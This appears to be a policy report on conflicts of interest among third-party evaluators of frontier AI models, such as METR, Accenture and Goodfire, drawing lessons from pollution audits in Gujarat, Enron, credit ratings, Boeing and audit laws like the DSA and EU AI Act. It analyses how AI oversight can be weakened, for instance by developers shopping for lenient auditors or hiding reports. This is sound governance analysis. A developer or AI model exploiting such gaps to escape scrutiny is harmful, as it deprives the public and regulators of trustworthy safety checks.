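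If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture would have to explain to its clients why it had recommended the product. An evaluator paid only a flat fee by Anthropic would not have that problem. Anthropic presents the connection as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and that knowledge could help Faculty design realistic tests. But Anthropic could have hired Accenture as an adviser without calling it an independent evaluator.

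The damage is limited because the agreement is not exclusive and because Anthropic has given METR, which it doesn't pay, more access than it has given its other evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. But Accenture plans to offer the same service to other developers. If it wins many of them, one firm that sells AI to businesses could become the most common auditor of AI.

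### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor the executives who run them give it money.

METR's policy rules out direct payment, the most obvious way to buy a favourable report. It doesn't rule out donations from people who invest in AI companies without running them, or friendships between evaluators and the staff whose work they evaluate. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models for METR's assessment of Anthropic's research.

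METR has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports this year. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do that, so METR's record is some evidence against the charge. But Sacks's objection is about structure, and a few critical reports can't show how METR would treat a finding that threatened its access.

METR has a sensible test for potential conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. The weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess how an outsider would react. If METR published the whole list, outsiders could judge for themselves.

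### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the attack.

According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. A company has to be able to enforce its confidentiality rules, and embedded evaluation makes those rules more important because outsiders work inside the company.

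The three describe a company retreating from openness. Mikita Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer, he wrote. Boise State Public Radio reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. All three consider the terms of the November programme inadequate and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

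These accounts don't directly contradict each other, since the three could have broken a rule and still be right about the programme. Mowshowitz doesn't decide whether the dismissals were justified, but warns that they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

That effect would matter even if OpenAI acted fairly. Suppose an employee knows about a failed safeguard but isn't sure the confidentiality rules allow them to mention it. After the dismissals, the safest choice is to say nothing. Every evaluator at OpenAI would then miss the same fact, and adding more auditors wouldn't help. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing a clear list of what staff may tell an assessor without permission.

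### The letter of 18 September

On the day that Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 people signed an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies must not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
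2. **Different viewpoints.** Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to publish their disagreements.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and redactions are narrow and temporary.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for instance with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that will survive such conclusions.
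5. **Access.** Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The first condition allows a company to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, so Anthropic's fee to Accenture could meet it. Accenture's business with Claude would meet it only if tens of thousands of users did not count as "significant".

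The second condition requires several organisations, but it does not require more than one of them to examine the same question. A company could meet most of it by giving each evaluator a separate topic, much as OpenAI has done. A stronger version would require at least two evaluators to examine each of the most important claims.

On access, Transluce states that its terms at OpenAI are not comparable to an employee's. METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer.

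Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, signed the letter. So did people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. They understand better than most what evaluators need, but their organisations would also gain from rules requiring companies to give evaluators access.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The letter points to a standard called AEF-1, which the forum wrote to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators fill in a checklist and publish it with their results. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

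People involved with the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after he published his map. His answer came on 3 December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which criticises the standard's rules on independence:

| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | The gap | His example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A competitor could have such control | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI |
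| Ownership | The evaluator discloses shares held by the developer or a competitor | Disclosure alone doesn't prevent the conflict | Goodfire again, if Anthropic has kept its stake |
| Employment | The evaluator states whether staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, finished consulting work and job offers | An evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the answer was still "No" |

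He adds that the standard is lax about family, friends and colleagues, can't deal with the hope of future access, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also complains that the 19-page standard leaves out most of the research on conflicts of interest in other fields.

The employment gap is the most serious of these, because a job offer can be worth far more to an evaluator than any fee. It is also easy to close by adding a question to AEF-1 like the one used by the scientific journal *PNAS*, which covers the previous 48 months. Such a question would have covered another of Bak-Coleman's examples, a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report who had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies in the report. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors already provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

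Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told readers more than the checklist question asked for. That counts in METR's favour, but it also shows that the standard relies on evaluators to volunteer the most important facts.

The Goodfire example is weaker because public announcements confirm Anthropic's investment but not that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire also has a connection to OpenAI, the company it is assessing. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract job for OpenAI than an audit, partly because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

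Many people who can evaluate a frontier model learned how at a frontier developer. If AEF-1 were stricter and banned everyone who had worked at one in the past four years, the field would be more independent but even smaller. As a compromise, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Evaluators could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how a system works while others write the conclusion.

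### One authority or several?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Microsoft sells AI systems, so it has an interest in who inspects them, but the warning is sound. It applies to a small group of non-profits, and even more to a single authority.

The case for a single authority is nevertheless stronger than it first seems. It would use the same threshold for every company, so that "High" or "safe enough" meant the same thing at OpenAI as at Anthropic. It would also be easier to secure. If each evaluator with deep access has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, five independent evaluators have a combined chance of

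1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

Most importantly, a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. Suppose a developer with a faulty model hires three independent auditors in private and publishes only the report it likes best. If each misses the fault 30% of the time, the chance of getting at least one clean report is

1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

If the same three auditors had to publish everything, the fault would go unreported only if all three missed it, which would happen 2.7% of the time. Several auditors are therefore better than one only if the company can't hide the reports it dislikes. If it can, a single auditor with a 30% miss rate is safer.

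Tom's Hardware reports that some critics of private evaluators see a parallel with conflicts of interest in accounting and conclude that only the state should evaluate AI developers. Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest firms, though it acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank doesn't choose them, whereas METR was in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it.

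A state monopoly on audits would have its own problems. If the single authority missed 30% of faults, no other auditor would be there to catch them. The authority would also need specialists whom developers can pay far more. A government that wanted its companies to win a race with another country might also prefer less thorough audits, and no second report would reveal what they missed.

Brundage and colleagues argue for private audits under public supervision. This could combine the main advantages of private and public auditing if the supervisor, not the developer, assigned the auditors. The supervisor could also set common thresholds, require auditors to file every report, and send a second team to check the most important claims. A developer that disliked an auditor would have to explain why to the supervisor instead of simply not inviting the auditor back. The supervisor could fund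 the audits by collecting a fee from all developers, which would create the pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants.

The supervisor would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit. It would also have to let teams use different methods. Common thresholds and reporting rules make audits easier to compare, but if the supervisor required every team to use the same test suite and AI judge, the teams could all fail for the same reason, and the chance that all of them missed a fault could rise back towards 20%.

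## What happened in other industries when companies chose and paid their auditors?

In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor (the auditee-pays model). The best evidence about this model comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers and the pollution regulator randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid the auditors from a common pool. A public supervisor of AI audits could assign and pay auditors in a similar way.

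### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's formal safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

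Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

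| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks |

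Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some auditors still filed false reports.

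The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

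### Which change made the difference?

The experiment had too few plants to test each new rule separately, so it tested them together and can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or re-checks.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. There is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, but they began for everyone at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

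The changes probably also depended on each other. A false report pays off for the auditor when

q × V > c × D

where q is the chance that an honest report loses the client, V is the value of the client's future fees, c is the chance that someone discovers a false report, and D is what the auditor would then lose. Suppose honesty has an 80% chance of losing a client worth 72,000 rupees. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the penalty must exceed 2.9 million rupees to deter lying. At 20%, a penalty of 288,000 rupees is enough.

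When auditors are assigned at random, an honest report is very unlikely to lose them future work. Re-checks make a false report more likely to be caught, and pay for accuracy means an auditor loses more when caught. Higher pay alone changes little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the money and skip the measurements.

The usual system already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but the audit reports were still unreliable. Making plants change auditors did not help much when they could choose another lenient one.

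Gujarat reformed its audit system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, plants pay a fixed fee, and the rules require re-checks. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes these rules as part of what the experiment tested. The experiment's results may not last. Duflo and colleagues followed the plants for only two years and warned that re-checkers could start colluding with auditors.

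### Enron and the valuable client

Enron, a US energy company, used partnerships run by its own finance chief to hide debts and losses. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen $25 million to audit its 2000 accounts, while the average among large companies in the Dow Jones index was $9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (2002). The fee was high partly because the work was complex. Enron also paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and other services.

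In February 2001, staff at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief. Fox News (2015) reports that they thought they could manage the risks, estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the company as a client. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

Even $100 million from Enron would have been only about 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from Enron's departure, but the partners who ran the Enron account depended on it much more than the firm did. An audit firm can therefore look financially independent of a client even when the people doing the audit depend on that client.

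The Congressional Research Service (2002) identified Andersen's extensive consulting for Enron as an important question for Congress. A ban on consulting would have removed only part of the conflict of interest, because the audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

### Shopping for a credit rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages and other loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate the safety of those securities. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the one that offered the highest rating.

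Choosing the highest of several ratings inflates the result even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one grade, the highest of their ratings will be about 0.85 grades too generous on average.

*The Credit Rating Crisis* found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded within a year, and that their downgrades were larger. This is consistent with banks shopping around for favorable ratings, but it doesn't prove that they did. Another version of the study, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), reports that more than 80% of the securities had ratings from two or three agencies. That left less room for shopping, so shopping can explain only part of the failure.

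Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence on the effect of who pays. One study compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

A US Senate investigation concluded that inaccurate top credit ratings were "a key cause of the financial crisis", according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, did little to change who pays the rating agencies, as Banker & Tradesman's *Panel Credit Raters Triggered Financial Crisis* points out. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to securities, but the final law replaced this with a study of the idea.

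### When Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. This saves the FAA money and gives it access to engineers who know the aircraft well. But Boeing employed the people who checked much of the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

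In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development and did not fully inform the FAA officials who needed to know. A 2020 congressional investigation cited a survey in which 39% of the Boeing certification staff who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

Delegating certification work to Boeing's own employees made it harder for the FAA to notice what Boeing had left out. Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over who does this work and by penalising managers who interfere with it, but the manufacturer still employs the staff. A regulator that relies on an AI developer's own tests would also find it harder to notice what the developer had left out.

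### Too few firms to punish

After Andersen's collapse, only four firms had the staff and international reach to audit most of the largest companies: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. A company that wants a new auditor may have only one option, because one of the four already audits it and two others sell it services they couldn't combine with an audit.

It is also hard to punish large audit firms when there are so few of them, because regulators can't easily threaten to close a firm they need. In 2005, US prosecutors let KPMG avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters in return for $456 million and a promise to reform. Many observers thought the government was afraid of losing another large audit firm.

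Duflo and colleagues note that concentration may have one advantage, because a large firm has a valuable reputation to protect. Andersen's record suggests that reputation isn't enough on its own.

### Inspectors for the auditors

After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It registers firms that audit companies on US stock markets, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of the firms' work and disciplines auditors. The act also moved the choice of auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors, but the company still pays the auditor.

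The PCAOB's funding is more independent, because it comes mainly from a compulsory fee. SEC (2026), an announcement from the US markets regulator that oversees the PCAOB, puts the board's 2026 budget at $362.1 million. Public companies contribute $280.3 million, and brokers and dealers $25.7 million. A company that dislikes an inspection can't stop paying, but the SEC approves the budget and cut it by 9.4% this year.

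There is some good evidence that inspections help. For years, several countries didn't allow PCAOB inspectors in, even though local firms audited US-listed companies. In a 2016 study, accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. He found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a company might fail and reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls. The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of countries may have differed in other ways.

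The PCAOB's own figures are harder to interpret. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that results improved again in 2025. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results at the six largest firms.

These rates don't apply to all audits, because inspectors select many audits based on risk. A deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong. A falling rate could also mean inspectors had become more lenient. Future rates may be hard to compare with these, because the PCAOB's chairman plans to revamp the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

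More than 20 years after its creation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) still has no formal definition of "audit quality". One of its members has asked whether it should adopt one, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

The PCAOB must keep its enforcement cases confidential until it reaches a settlement or final decision, which gives audit firms a reason to delay. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports an SEC official's complaint that firms try to "slow roll" cases for this reason.

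### Bans and rotation

Sarbanes-Oxley also bans auditors from selling their audit clients some other services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial computer systems. The client's directors must approve most services that remain legal. The ban removes an obvious conflict of interest, but research on whether such services made audits worse has given mixed results.

The act requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, but the company can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen had supported requiring companies to change firms, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The European Union went further in 2014, generally limiting an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, though member states could allow extensions. A new firm brings a fresh view of the accounts, but it knows less about the business and may miss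 problems in its first years.

### Wirecard under the new rules

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. At the time of the collapse, Germany had a new public body to oversee auditors, and the EU's new rules on auditor rotation and other services were in force, but EY had not yet reached the limit on how long it could audit Wirecard.

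Wirecard claimed that trustees held its money in Asian bank accounts. The central failure was that EY, its auditor, reportedly relied for several years on documents from a trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the bank directly. An independent auditor could have made the same mistake, and an auditor eager to please Wirecard would still have discovered the problem if it had asked the bank, though it might have kept quiet.

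In 2023, the German oversight body fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients. These penalties came almost three years after investors had lost their money.

### Underwriters Laboratories and TÜV

Product testing shows that auditing can work reasonably well even when companies pay for their own audits. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894 with money from insurers, who wanted to know which electrical products caused fires. An insurer that relied on a lenient test would have had to pay for the damage.

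Germany's TÜV inspection bodies have a similar origin. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Several competing companies now use the TÜV name and inspect cars, machines and medical devices.

In both systems, customers now pay for most tests themselves, but other bodies have a say in the standards and in who may do the testing:

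| What is tested | Who chooses and pays | Who sets the standard | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical products at UL | The manufacturer | Committees with members from industry, government and consumer groups | The US workplace safety agency, for products used at work |
| Cars at a TÜV company | The owner | German and EU law | German authorities |
| Industrial products at a TÜV company | The manufacturer | Standards bodies and EU law | Germany's national accreditation body |
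| Accounts of US listed companies | The company's independent directors choose, and the company pays | Separate boards for accounting and auditing, under the SEC | The PCAOB |

A car owner has little power over a TÜV company, because the company has millions of other customers. A large industrial client can have more, because losing its business would matter. TÜV SÜD had accreditation and a respected name, but in 2018 its Brazilian subsidiary declared a dam at Brumadinho stable for its client, the mining company Vale. The dam collapsed four months later, killing 270 people. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

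### Would the same repairs work for AI?

AI evaluators also face conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture, and although METR takes no fee, it still depends on Anthropic to invite it. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors by who controls them. Their highest grade requires that someone other than the audited company appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access.

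But Gujarat's reform also needed a way to check the auditors. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone had the same legal limits, so a large gap between the two readings was good evidence of a bad audit.

Many properties of AI systems have no standard measure. A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software used to run the test, so a large gap between two auditors' scores doesn't show that either was careless or dishonest. A regulator that wanted to pay auditors for accuracy would first have to decide which harness gave the accurate score.

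Even an agreed test may be too imprecise for a re-check to catch a dishonest auditor. If two honest teams each ran the trial of novices described earlier, chance alone would typically make their results differ by about 10 percentage points. An auditor could take 5 points off the result, and a re-check would rarely reveal it. Changing how auditors are paid would remove one reason to cheat, but it wouldn't make the test more precise or valid.

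Financial accounts fall somewhere in between, because they follow detailed common rules but still require judgement, for instance about what a loan is worth. Independent payment helps even then, because an auditor without a stake in the answer is more likely to judge fairly, although the public still can't tell from this whether the judgement was right.

Gujarat's method could work now for some AI claims. A second team could repeat a random 20% of an evaluator's tests with the same prompts, harness and model version. It could also check whether a developer ran every test its safety policy requires. These checks would catch invented results and careless work, but not a badly chosen test.

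Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder in AI. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, far more than the number of organisations with deep experience of frontier models. A pollution audit takes about three days on site, whereas an AI evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need time to learn about a client. That could suit AI, as long as the developer couldn't end the assignment early.

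### An "auditor of auditors" and a common fund

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose several tiers of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities, because someone who can assess a company's cybersecurity may know little about biology.

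They recommend standard terms for audits to keep developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, and public reviews of audit quality funded by developers, charities, investors and insurers. These reviews could serve part of the purpose of Gujarat's re-checks if the reviewers saw the original evidence and not just the published report.

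Accreditation would be most useful for checking an auditor's competence, security and independence. If a claim had no agreed measure, the accrediting body could check only whether the auditor had followed a sensible procedure. The body would also need to be willing to remove a bad auditor, which was difficult in accounting because there were only four large firms. New AI audit firms would therefore make accreditation more effective, as long as its requirements didn't keep them out.

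To change how evaluators are paid, Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, to a common fund. By their figures for 2025, this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

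Fifty million dollars would pay for 50 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give. Finding enough qualified auditors is therefore a bigger obstacle than money.

The fund's main weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, should provide the initial funding. If a large contributor threatened to leave after a critical report, the fund might start choosing more lenient evaluators, which would move the conflict of interest from the evaluator to the fund. A compulsory fee, like the one that pays for the PCAOB, would prevent this but require a law.

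## Do audit laws for AI supply the missing checks?

Several governments have passed laws on AI audits, but nearly all of these laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. They differ more in who decides what counts as acceptable, who else can examine the evidence, and what happens to a company that fails.

Two laws, New York City's rules on hiring software and the EU's Digital Services Act for large online platforms, are old enough to have results, though neither was written for frontier models.

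### New York City's hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

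The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

If a tool recommends 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio for women is 0.67. Auditors of hiring tools have this common measure, which auditors of frontier AI lack. But the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, has complied with Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws still apply.

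The ratio also depends on whose data the audit uses. Employers that use the same tool may share an audit based on their pooled records. Suppose ten equally large employers each select 30% of men. Nine of them also select 30% of women, but the tenth selects only 15%. The pooled rate for women is 28.5%, which gives a ratio of 0.95, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company sells software for these audits, discuss further problems with data reliability and the choice of demographic groups.

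The bigger problem was that few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered. An employer without a report might use no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the law.

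The city's enforcers had the same difficulty. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called their work "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a summary from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

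Laws for frontier AI should largely avoid this problem because only a few well-known companies exceed their thresholds for computing power or revenue. A regulator would quickly notice if OpenAI didn't publish an audit. But if a law doesn't set a limit that the result must meet, an audit would be as uninformative about a frontier model as it is about a hiring tool.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

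The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

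The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to report what it has done about them or justify doing something else. The company may remove confidential material from the published audit report, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete text. When Anthropic redacted the report on its pace of research, METR's readers had no regulator that received the complete text.

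The first reports came out in late 2024, many of them by large accounting firms. Auditors found that platforms met most of their duties and failed some. A single failure makes the overall opinion negative, so several well-known platforms received a negative opinion despite mostly positive individual conclusions. This makes the overall opinion a poor way to compare companies.

Auditors also lacked a fixed standard for judging risk. The act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections, but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so auditors often had to rely on benchmarks that the companies had defined. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left readers without an independent opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

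The act's most useful feature for verification is that outside researchers, as well as auditors, can get evidence. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. The company doesn't choose the researchers, but it can ask the regulator to amend a request if disclosure would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets. Detailed rules for this route took effect in October 2025. Article 40 also gives eligible researchers access to data that is public on the platform.

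In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for breaches involving its blue checkmarks and advertising archive. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for instance by scraping, and its application process created unnecessary barriers. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, nearly a year before the first audit reports appeared, so it did not rely on an auditor to find the problem.

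X's ban on scraping resembles the clause in OpenAI's terms that forbids users to extract ChatGPT's answers automatically. The European Commission could overrule X's terms because Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access. The EU's AI Act gives no such right to researchers who want to repeat a developer's safety test.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Only the European Commission can enforce these rules, through its AI Office.

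Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate a model itself. It can do so when a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

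This is the reverse of the embedded evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the developer invites the evaluator. But Article 92 leaves many practical details to implementing rules, including how the Commission selects experts and how an evaluation proceeds. How much an evaluation can find will depend on the access and time those rules allow.

The power was four months old in early December 2026, so it is too early to judge it by its results. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the act, has been in use longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

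Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could matter a lot because the field is so small. Developers appoint the evaluators and define the levels of risk they consider acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge their choices.

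The Code also has a version of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. After releasing a model, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to it for research. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model and publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow basic rules such as leaving users' data alone. But the developer decides who gets access, and researchers it turns down can't appeal to a regulator as they can under the Digital Services Act.

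### Illinois: audits of a developer's own rules

Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the thresholds as more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

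The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill the governor signed, requires the auditor to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on "frontier AI frameworks". The developer writes its own framework, a document explaining how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it then does, and who is responsible.

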